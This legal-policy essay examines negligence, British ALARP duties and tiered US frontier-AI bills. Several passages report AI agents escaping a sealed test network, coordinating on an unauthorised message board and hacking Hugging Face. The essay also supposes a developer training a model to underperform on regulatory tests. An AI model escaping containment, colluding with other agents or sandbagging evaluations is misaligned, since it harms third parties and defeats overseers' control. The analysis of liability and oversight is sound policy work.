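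Published standards are evidence of what care requires, but they don't bind the court. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), a federal appeals court said that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive" (quoted in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper*, a list of later cases that cite Hand's opinion). So a developer can follow a standard and still be negligent if the standard was too weak. It can also take reasonable care while departing from a standard if it has a good reason, such as a better test.

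Breaking a statute is usually worse for the defendant. If the legislature passed the statute to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred, many courts treat the violation as conclusive proof of negligence, and California courts presume negligence unless the defendant can justify or excuse the violation. Suppose a large Californian developer skips a containment test it promised in its framework, and an escaped model then damages a hospital's computers. The developer has violated SB 53, and the hospital would argue that this proves negligence. The developer would reply that SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, and that a $5 million repair bill is a different kind of harm. It isn't clear who would win, but the jury could probably hear about the broken promise even if the presumption didn't apply.

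Obeying the statute doesn't prove the developer took reasonable care unless the legislature says it does. A developer that kept every promise in a weak framework could still lose a negligence case.

### What would a court compare?

A claimant's lawyer would probably start with competitors' published safety frameworks. If three competitors monitor their models during dangerous tests, a defendant that doesn't is in much the same position as the owner of the *Hooper*. It can still argue that its models were weaker or that it had a different safeguard. Because a framework shows only what a company promised, the claimant would also want evidence that the competitors did the monitoring and that it worked.

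The lawyer would also look at guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. NIST published a general AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024, both voluntary. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, expect courts to consider both documents alongside the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. They think courts would probably regard NIST's recommendations as reasonable, because the agency consulted widely and has a reputation for being even-handed.

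The most damaging evidence might come from the developer itself. Companies that warn publicly that their models could help criminals or escape control can't easily say later that nobody could have foreseen it. Internal emails, test results and an auditor's rejected recommendation could show more precisely what they knew. A general warning that AI could be dangerous has limited value to a claimant, though, because identifying the precaution a developer should have taken requires more specific evidence, such as a record that a particular model reached the internet from a sealed test.

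### Are many developers already in breach?

Kierans and colleagues argue that many AI companies already appear to be breaching a duty of care. Their main example is that many frontier developers, according to a 2024 source, don't appear to follow NIST's suggestion to plan how to halt the development or deployment of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. They rely on *The T.J. Hooper* to argue that a court could require such a plan even if most companies don't have one. They acknowledge that some companies may have unpublished plans.

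This argument has some merit. Writing a plan is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. Some developers have also made a similar commitment by signing the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, in which they promised to proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. A court could decide that they were right and the others were too lax, as Hand did with the radios.

But the paper doesn't show that developers are in breach. It calls a halt plan "the accepted standard of practice" but also reports that many developers don't seem to have one, so the argument has to rest on what is reasonable rather than accepted. Its account of *The T.J. Hooper* is also doubtful, because it describes sailing without a radio as common practice, whereas Coxe found that nearly every tug had one and Hand found that practice varied. The evidence about developers dates from before SB 53 required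 them to publish frameworks, so a court would need to examine what each company has now.

Causation would be harder to prove, because the claimant would have to show that a reasonable halt plan would have stopped the work before the accident. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the captains more or less conceded the equivalent point. An AI company might not follow its plan, since halting can be very expensive when a competitor is about to release a similar model. There is also no negligence claim until someone suffers a loss that a halt would have prevented. The paper's argument therefore works better as a warning to developers without a plan than as a finding that they have broken the law.

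### The Hugging Face incident and foreseeability

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, but they got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 AI agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

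A negligence case about the incident would depend heavily on what OpenAI knew beforehand. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that in late May an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents that were misusing a shared software service, but staff decided not to stop the test. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the service, and they shut it down. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents got out again the next day. OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

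A claimant would say that the risk was obvious after 5 July, and that waiting another week or two would have been a small burden compared with the damage the agents might do. OpenAI could reply that it had responded sensibly by removing credentials and blocking the routes it knew about, and that the agents escaped through a flaw nobody had discovered. Negligence law requires reasonable care, which doesn't always prevent harm. The claimant would answer that a careful company expects undiscovered flaws and adds other safeguards in case one fails.

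OpenAI also says that the leaders handling the July response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. This might help explain the mistake, but courts generally treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge. METR's report wouldn't settle whether OpenAI took reasonable care, because its investigators studied the agents' behaviour and left OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes out of scope.

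The incident matters even more for the next case, because no frontier developer can now easily say that nobody had seen anything like it. OpenAI could at least make that argument in July, since Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and lists precautions including more isolated test environments, tighter internet access and closer monitoring of the models' reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models hacked real systems during testing.

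American evidence rules generally stop claimants from using improvements made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent before it, because companies might otherwise be afraid to fix things. So Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's new safeguards to prove carelessness in July. But a victim of a later escape could cite them as precautions the industry already knew about, and a competitor that hadn't adopted anything similar would have to explain why.

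Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026 over the Hugging Face hack. It argues that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*) and alleges that OpenAI knew the agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit". The case may never produce a ruling on reasonable care, because the agents hacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit. The nonprofit claims it was harmed by having to divert resources to educating regulators and the public (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*), and a court might not accept that as a sufficient injury to bring the case.

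### The limits of negligence law

Some harms would be too large for any developer to pay for. Suppose a $200 million precaution would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a reasonable developer would take the precaution. But a developer with only $50 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $50 million, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

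Compulsory insurance would help compensate victims, but insurers can pay only so much too. American law caps the nuclear industry's liability at the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues note that this gets victims paid quickly but does not limit the damage itself. Liability for smaller accidents can still encourage some precautions that guard against larger ones, since a network that contains a minor escape may also contain a major one. For the largest risks, the arithmetic supports the conclusion of van der Merwe and colleagues that the law needs rules that apply before the harm.

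Causation is harder to prove when someone other than the developer directly causes the harm. If a criminal uses a model to steal a bank customer's password, the customer may never learn that AI was involved. Even if she does, the developer can blame the criminal. Courts increasingly reject this defence when the misuse was foreseeable, and the developer's own warnings would help show that it was. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, and states could differ in how they treat AI developers.

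A developer might also try to blame the model. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) raises the worry that an AI system's independence can shield the people behind it, because nobody chose the particular harmful act. It suggests that courts examine the system's safety architecture as evidence of how much care those people took. The ordinary rules may be enough for an escape during testing, because a developer that isolated a model in case it tried to get out would struggle to argue that the attempt was unforeseeable.

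Another objection is that courts act too late, because a case can take years, most cases settle without a ruling, and frontier models change every few months. Still, companies can respond to the threat of a lawsuit without losing one first, and lawyers can give advice based on a competitor's accident. A court can also order a company to stop a dangerous practice before it causes more harm, as the nonprofit suing OpenAI has requested. But the claimant needs evidence of the danger, and the company holds most of that evidence.

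Finally, jurors may misjudge rare risks because they see the case after the accident, when a one-in-ten-thousand event can look inevitable. In a 1995 experiment, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Three-quarters of those deciding in advance thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the cost. Most of those told that the flood had happened thought the city was negligent not to have paid.

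Judges may do somewhat better than juries, and both of Hand's cases were admiralty cases, which judges normally decide without a jury. But judges also know that the accident happened. Expert witnesses can explain the probabilities, though experts' estimates for frontier AI differ by large factors. A careful developer's best protection is probably a record from before the accident that shows which risks it considered, what each precaution would have cost, and why it made its choice, though this record would help the claimant if the reasons were bad.

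## What does "so far as is reasonably practicable" demand?

In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the company was careless, and under the Hand formula the company can decline any precaution that costs more than the expected loss. Under British safety law, the company has to prove that it did enough, and it may have to pay for precautions that cost several times the expected loss.

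The main statute is the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*. Section 2 requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 requires employers, with the same qualification, to protect other people, such as customers and neighbours, from risks that their business creates.

Breaking either duty is a crime, even if nobody gets hurt. In a 1993 case about London's Science Museum, the prosecution said that a badly maintained cooling system could have released legionella bacteria into the street. It didn't have to show that anyone had breathed them in, because the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in section 3 means the possibility of danger. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, cites this ruling in its guidance for inspectors.

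Under section 40, once the prosecution has shown that the company exposed someone to a risk, the company has to prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". If the evidence is evenly balanced, the company loses. Lawyers writing in SHP (2023), a magazine for safety managers, start with section 40 when a client who has had an accident asks whether it met its duty.

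### Gross disproportion

The test for what is reasonably practicable is older than the Act. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow sued the Board, which ran the mines, after a section of underground roadway in a coal mine collapsed and killed her husband. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have cost too much, according to the Barbados Labour Department's summary of the case, *Reasonably Practicable*. The Court of Appeal ruled against the Board, deciding that high cost alone was no defence.

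Lord Justice Asquith said that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, the risk being insignificant compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

In the earlier example, a developer could decline to spend $500,000 to remove an expected loss of $100,000. Under *Edwards*, it would have to show that spending five times the expected loss is grossly disproportionate, which might be true for a minor risk but not for a serious one.

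### The regulator's method

HSE tells its inspectors to begin with good practice. For example, if an official code says that toxic gas tanks at a chemical plant need a second shut-off valve, the company should fit one. It normally doesn't have to calculate whether the valve is worth the money, because the cost was weighed against the risk when the code was written. HSE thinks it probably makes most of its judgements this way. But it warns that a practice the whole industry follows isn't necessarily good practice, and that a code can go out of date as technology improves.

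Good practice may not cover every risk at the plant, so the company next looks for further measures. It could build a containment wall, store less gas or switch to a safer chemical. It only has to consider hazards that could foreseeably cause harm, but it must look at the plant as a whole rather than one pipe at a time.

Then the company weighs the cost of each measure against the risk it would remove. The cost includes construction, maintenance and lost production, minus any savings. It doesn't depend on what the company can afford, so a firm close to bankruptcy has to build the same wall as a profitable one. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) valued preventing one death at about £1 million. Suppose the wall would remove a 1-in-20,000 yearly chance of a leak that kills 100 neighbours. It would prevent 0.005 expected deaths a year, or 0.2 over forty years, a benefit of about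 £200,000.

Finally, the company may refuse the wall only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of HSE's view from a pipeline operators' association, puts the test as a formula. The company can reject a measure if

costs ÷ benefits > disproportion factor

HSE has no rule for calculating the factor. According to HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, its nuclear directorate starts from the factors HSE gave to a 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. The company would have to build any wall that cost up to £2 million if the factor were 10, but only up to £400,000 if it were 2.

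Policy Exchange, a think tank that dislikes the standard, presents 10 to 1 and 2 to 1 as legally required ratios in its *Fingleton Review Comment*, but HSE calls them rules of thumb. HSE also says that a cost-benefit analysis can't be a company's only argument or justify falling below good practice. If several measures are reasonably practicable, the company should choose the option or combination that leaves the least risk, and HSE won't accept a much cheaper one that protects people less.

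### Three bands of risk

Some risks are too high for any company to justify by pointing to the cost of reducing them. HSE sorts risks into three bands by the yearly chance that an activity will kill a particular person.

| Band | Yearly risk to a worker | Yearly risk to a member of the public | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity must stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it |
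| Tolerable | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1 million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1 million | The activity can go ahead if the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in 1 million | Below 1 in 1 million | HSE usually asks for nothing more, but the company must still take any reasonably practicable measure |

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits rarely matter, because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, for example, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died at work.

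The risk to each person can look small even when one accident at a site could kill hundreds. HSE therefore proposes a separate limit for a single major industrial site. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived this limit from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the limit may not suit very different hazards, such as a burst dam. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 50 people, but sets no frequency limit.

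HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, but says that it doesn't intend to change the principles behind the bands.

### The safety case

In most workplaces, nobody outside the company checks this reasoning until an inspector visits or something goes wrong. In some dangerous industries, the company must set it out in advance in a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that it has controlled the risks of a particular system in a particular setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for nuclear power in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI. Operators of the most hazardous chemical sites must show in a similar document, the safety report, that they have reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP (HSE, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*).

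The chemical plant's safety case might start with the claim that a gas leak is very unlikely to reach the houses. It would break this into smaller claims, such as that the valves close within ten seconds, and attach test records for each. It would also list the measures the company rejected and explain why they cost too much for the risk they would have removed. The company writes the case because it knows the plant best, and the regulator looks for gaps in it.

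The consequences of an unconvincing safety case depend on the industry. For a new design, HSE can reject the case, ask the company to consider another option or use its enforcement powers to stop further work. An offshore oil platform can't operate until the regulator has accepted its safety case. A chemical site can usually keep running while its operator argues with the regulator about the safety report, but the regulator must shut the site down if its safety measures are seriously deficient. Companies can appeal against enforcement notices to a tribunal.

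HSE also says it couldn't reject a design if doing so would make the essence of the business impossible. It could then only ask how to make that design as safe as reasonably practicable. HSE expects such cases to be rare.

The process can produce a lot of paperwork without making anyone safer. The government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, 2025) recommended that safety cases go back to being documents for the company's own use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval".

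### The European challenge

The European Commission thought the British standard demanded too little. A 1989 directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", and doesn't mention cost. In 2005 the Commission took the United Kingdom to the European Court of Justice in Case C-127/05, *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom*. The Commission accepted that employers can't remove every risk, but argued that they should remain responsible for any accident that harms a worker, except in extraordinary circumstances beyond their control. It objected that British law let employers avoid this responsibility by showing that a precaution would have cost too much.

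The United Kingdom replied that the directive sets out what employers must do and leaves each country to decide who is liable when something goes wrong. It also said that its defence was narrow and took no account of the employer's finances. It added that British employers face criminal penalties, which deter them more than damages do because employers can insure against damages.

The Court dismissed the case on 14 June 2007. It held that the directive doesn't require employers to be liable without fault, and that the Commission, which had to prove a breach, hadn't shown how the British wording reduced employers' duty. The Court therefore didn't have to decide whether gross disproportion is a good test. HSE's *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007) announced that the Court had upheld the standard, but the judgment is narrower than that.

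### Applying the standard to a frontier developer

It isn't clear how far the 1974 Act already covers AI developers. Section 3 protects anyone an employer's business puts at risk, which might include the victims of a dangerous model trained in Britain, but Parliament was thinking of physical workplaces. So suppose a new statute expressly gave frontier developers the same duty, and one of them has a model that might help people make biological weapons. The developer is deciding whether to test the model for another month and restrict its riskiest biology features to vetted laboratories.

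The developer would first look for good practice but find little. Feakins and colleagues point out that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is probably the closest equivalent.

Finding further measures is easier. The developer could test for longer, restrict access, monitor users more closely or keep the model to itself. Because the standard favours the option that leaves the least risk, the developer would have to justify rejecting each stricter option. SB 53 has no such requirement. Under the FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risk, a hugely beneficial model might pass with a dangerous flaw that would be cheap to fix, whereas the British standard would require the developer to fix it.

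The developer would probably also have to write a safety case. Anthropic and Google DeepMind already refer to safety cases in their frameworks, but Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term without much of the method. They mostly try to show that a finished model passed its tests. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing confirms only part of that. By this standard, the developer should have begun its safety case before training, with its reasons for keeping or removing dangerous biology data.

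The hardest step is weighing the cost against the risk. Suppose the extra month and the restrictions would cost £50 million, and the worst plausible outcome is a pandemic that kills a million people. If these precautions remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of the pandemic, they prevent 100 expected deaths, worth £100 million at HSE's 2001 figure, and the developer has to take them. If they remove a 1-in-10-million chance, the benefit is only £100,000, and even a disproportion factor of 10, HSE's highest, would justify spending no more than £1 million. Experts could easily disagree about the probability by this factor of 1,000, so the probability estimate can affect the answer far more than the choice of disproportion factor.

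The burden of proof may therefore matter more than the factor. If nobody can show which probability is right, the developer hasn't proved that the precautions were grossly disproportionate, so it loses. HSE's general approach also calls for stricter measures as uncertainty grows. The developer could fairly object that it has to prove something nobody knows how to measure, but it chose to build the model and the public had no say in the risk.

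The developer might also argue that a less careful rival will release a similar model if it waits, as Anthropic argued when it dropped its pledge to pause. HSE allows companies to take account of risks that a precaution transfers to other people. Its example is a ventilation system that protects workers by pumping fumes outside, where the public breathes them. This added danger reduces the benefit of the ventilation. However, the company's own system moves those fumes, whereas a rival developer decides for itself whether to release a model. A court would probably want strong evidence that waiting would make the world more dangerous.

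### What if the worst outcome is unlimited?

Some researchers worry that an advanced AI system could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers assess a risk by combining its probability with its severity. If there were even a negligible chance of such an outcome, they write, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because a developer can still deploy the model if it considers further precautions grossly disproportionate to the improvement they would bring.

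This doesn't work if the loss really is infinite. The developer can refuse a precaution only if

cost > disproportion factor × reduction in probability × loss

If the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability makes the right-hand side infinite, so no finite cost can exceed it. The developer would have to take every precaution that might help at all, including never releasing the model. A disproportion factor can't solve this, because it only makes the right-hand side bigger.

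ALARP gives an answer if the loss is finite. Eight billion deaths at £1 million each come to £8,000 trillion. Removing a one-in-a-billion chance of that loss is worth £8 million, so with a factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £80 million, which the largest companies can afford. But HSE took its £1 million from a figure that the transport department used to appraise new roads, and someone who also counts the loss of future generations would choose a far larger number. Also, nobody knows how to measure a one-in-a-billion change in the risk of extinction.

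The law could instead set a limit on risk that developers must meet whatever the cost. HSE accepts that society may reject a hazard because its consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood", but its existing figures don't provide a sensible limit for extinction, so a legislature would have to choose its own. A 1-in-20,000 yearly chance that everyone dies would fall in the tolerable band for each member of the public, although it amounts to 400,000 expected deaths a year. Extending the 50-death limit to extinction would be too strict. If an accident that kills twice as many people has to be half as likely, one that kills eight billion would have to be rarer than about 1 in 800 billion a year, which no developer could demonstrate.

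ALARP is more useful for choosing between precautions. A developer comparing two test environments can see that it should pay slightly more for the one that closes a known escape route, without having to put a monetary value on extinction. A regulator or a court could still decide that the developer should have done more.

### Is the standard too vague for criminal law?

People should be able to find out what the criminal law requires before they act. A company can't tell from the phrase "reasonably practicable" how much to spend, and a jury may decide years later that it should have spent more. In its interim report, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) said that difficulty interpreting the phrase had encouraged a culture of risk aversion, which affected costs and timetables.

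Judges don't all agree on the test either. In *Baker v Quantum* (2011), a case about factory workers with hearing loss, a Supreme Court judge called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statutory wording. The Taskforce's final report recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk, according to *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025). Nail's law firm had proposed a very similar test. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) reports that the government supported all 47 of the Taskforce's recommendations in March 2026. The government told the UK Parliament that an independent panel would review how the nuclear industry and its regulators interpret HSE's risk bands.

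In Britain, the usual reply to the complaint about vagueness is that a company that has done its duty should already have its defence on file. In 1975, an MP asked the government to put the burden of proof back on the prosecution. Harold Walker, an employment minister, refused, saying that defendants "will already have considered as part of their statutory duty" which precautions were practicable (Hansard, 1975). In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that section 40, which puts the burden on defendants, was compatible with the presumption of innocence, partly because defendants had chosen to run a regulated business and should know what they had done to make it safe. The court also noted that defendants didn't face prison, but that part of its reasoning no longer holds because Parliament made prison possible for these offences in 2008.

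Supporters can also point to the fall in workplace deaths since the Act became law. Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, put the number at more than 650 a year then and below 200 later. They acknowledge that social and economic trends may have contributed, and the decline of coal mining and heavy industry must have helped.

The British reply is less convincing for frontier AI. A factory owner can usually stay out of trouble by following published codes, so the vagueness of the statute rarely matters. A frontier developer has few codes to follow, and it might have honestly recorded that it couldn't estimate the risk. A regulator could reduce this problem by writing codes and issuing warnings first, with criminal penalties only for developers that ignored them. American AI laws already provide for civil penalties, and legislatures could also reverse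 the burden of proof in those cases. The Constitution limits how far they can make criminal defendants prove their innocence, but gives them more freedom in civil cases.

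## How could the duty rise with the developer and the risk?

The British safety duty has the same wording for a bakery as for a chemical plant. The plant has to do more because its accidents would be worse, so more precautions are worth their cost. American AI laws mostly divide developers into classes instead and give each class its own list of duties.

### Three ways to grade a duty

A law can place heavier duties on certain people or companies, place them on anyone handling more dangerous things, or require a higher standard of care. Road transport has examples of each. A bus company needs a licence that a family with a car doesn't. A lorry full of petrol must carry warning signs, whoever owns it. A bus company in California must use the "utmost care" to protect paying passengers, while an ordinary driver only has to take reasonable care.

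AI laws that grade duties by developer usually use revenue or spending. A regulator can check these in the company's accounts, and a high threshold spares start-ups, but they are only a rough guide to danger. A model's capabilities are a better guide, but they are harder to establish. For example, if a law required stronger security once a model could help someone make a biological weapon, somebody would have to find out whether it could. A legislature could also vary the standard itself, by requiring reasonable care of most developers and applying the British gross disproportion test to those with the most dangerous models.

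A duty to take reasonable care already grows with the risk, even if the law doesn't divide developers into classes. But an audit might cost a start-up nearly as much as it costs a large developer, so a law that required every developer to have one would take up a far larger share of the start-up's budget. This is probably why the American laws, which consist mostly of procedural requirements, rely so heavily on the developer's size.

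Utah's HB 286 would have graded duties by size and by use. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill's heaviest duties fell on developers that trained models with more than 10^26 operations and earned at least $500 million a year. These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and to have a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House opposed it.

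### The case for regulating companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI law should mainly target large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They take no position on how strict the duties should be.

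Some critics of training-compute thresholds think the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what it can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, although its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Such models also do better when they spend longer on a question, and a training threshold doesn't count the computing power they use to answer.

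Even training compute is hard to count. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on one model and the same on a second model trained on the first one's answers. Neither model reaches 10^26 alone, but together they use 1.6 × 10^26. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) supports counting the first, or "teacher", model, and argues that leaving out repeated or abandoned work would let developers hide much of the development process from oversight. The FRONTIER Act counts the original training run and later modifications, but doesn't mention teacher models or failed runs.

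The law could avoid these problems by listing the dangerous capabilities that trigger new duties. But a developer that takes on new duties whenever it discovers such a capability has a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a model's capabilities are hardest to judge during training, when some of the risks may first appear.

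Some risks also don't come from any single model. An employee might sabotage the company's safety systems, or a foreign government might steal a powerful training method. A developer might have one model that can carry out long projects but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a weaker model that has it. Each could be fairly safe alone, but the two are more dangerous when someone can use them together.

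Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks. A bank keeps running its products, so its mistakes can make a safe product risky overnight, while a drug company's later mistakes usually can't make pills it has already shipped more dangerous. AI developers also keep running and changing their products after release. The Hugging Face incident supports the comparison, since the trouble came partly from how OpenAI isolated its test network and from its decision to continue after a warning.

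Regulating the company also makes it less important to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so requiring a report for each new model would lead to arguments about which changes count. A company could instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found, and report major decisions in between.

### What would a spending threshold miss?

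Spending is a proxy too, and accountants would have to decide which salaries and data centres to include. The sample definition covers only research with the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad, roughly human-level abilities, and a company's lawyers could dispute whether its research has that aim. Ball and Ramakrishnan's better argument is that companies and their budgets change more slowly than models and are easier for legislators to follow.

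A developer might try to stay below the threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law. They also expect such tricks to be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier.

Ball and Ramakrishnan find it harder to answer the objection that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. If a model that cost $2 billion to develop can help make a biological weapon, a competitor might match it two years later for $50 million. The law would then cover only the first company. Newsom raised a similar problem when he vetoed SB 1047. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that the most advanced developers would still need their own rules, but admit that they have no very good answer for the rest. They mention restrictions on possessing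 and using powerful models, which could threaten personal liberty, and investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

A legislature could reduce the problem by basing one duty on a developer's size and another on its model's capabilities. Large developers would have to test for dangerous capabilities, and any developer whose model had them, large or small, would need safeguards. A large developer would then gain less by skipping the tests, because that would itself be a violation. A small developer could still avoid learning whether its model had dangerous capabilities, unless the government tested the model or the law required a cheaper version of the tests.

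### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act combines a computing threshold with tests of company size. Rep. Jay Obernolte says in a press release from his office that the Act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a mixed trigger could be a sensible step towards regulating companies directly.

The figures here come from the July bill, whose future is uncertain. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan published a summary on 19 November 2026 of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by 29 November. The bill expires in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*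 that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

A company enters the lowest tier, "frontier developer", when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The other two tiers depend on its revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. The company has to check its figures on the first day of each month.

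Suppose three companies have each trained a model above the computing threshold.

| Company | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supermarket chain that trained one model | $90 billion | $300 million | Frontier developer |
| A research lab that sells very little | $200 million | $12 billion | Large |
| A chatbot company | $20 billion | $15 billion | Very large |

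All three must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents. The research lab and the chatbot company must also write and follow a safety framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, and normally send the government a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. Only the chatbot company needs an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

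The tiers don't limit the Act's emergency power. If any of the three companies, including the supermarket, had a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model.

### The research lab and the rising threshold

The research lab has spent more than the $10 billion required for the top tier, but it avoids the adequacy assessment because its revenue is too low. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, calls this a loophole. If the lab had revenue of only $40 million, it would miss the middle tier too and wouldn't need a safety framework. A company that keeps its best model for internal research could be in this position, although a model that escaped from its test network could do as much damage as one that escaped from the chatbot company's.

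Low revenue seems a poor reason to excuse the lab, since a company that can spend $12 billion on development can afford an assessment. California's SB 53 is even more lenient here. Its heavier duties start at $500 million of revenue in a single year, so the lab wouldn't need a framework under that law either.

King would put a company in the top tier if it passed either test. That would catch the research lab, but also the supermarket, whose revenue comes almost entirely from groceries. Using the spending test alone, as in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, would put the lab in the top tier and the supermarket in the lowest. This would have a smaller drawback. Because the bill counts money spent on security and evaluation, a developer just short of $10 billion could enter the top tier by hiring more safety testers.

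The bill adds together the revenue and spending of affiliated companies, which should stop a developer from splitting up to avoid a tier. But the July text from the U.S. House defines an affiliate as a company that has a relationship of control with another "through an intermediary". A literal reading would exclude a subsidiary that the developer owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Congress could easily correct it.

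King also objects that the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the computing threshold but never lower it. Suppose a new training method lets a developer match today's best models with 3 × 10^25 operations. The new model would fall outside the Act, and even the emergency power wouldn't cover it, so Congress would have to amend the law.

This restriction fits badly with the bill's requirement that the Under Secretary review the thresholds at least every two years and consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because the same computing power produces a more capable model. Cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise it, because more companies can afford 10^26 operations. The Under Secretary could act only on the second reason. The restriction does give developers some certainty, since no official could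 extend the law to smaller models without a vote in Congress.

The money thresholds can also only go up, but that is easier to defend. Inflation gradually brings smaller companies above a fixed dollar amount, so an official would normally need to raise it.

King would let the Under Secretary raise or lower the computing threshold. He would also count a model as a frontier model if it scored high enough on tests chosen by the Department of Commerce. This would cover the efficient model in the example, but only if somebody tested it. A developer that didn't want the law to apply to its model could avoid the tests or train the model to do badly on them, so the government would probably have to run some of them itself.

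### When do benefits outweigh a catastrophic risk?

Under the FRONTIER Act, mitigation of catastrophic risk is "acceptable" if it is "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a frontier model "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk".

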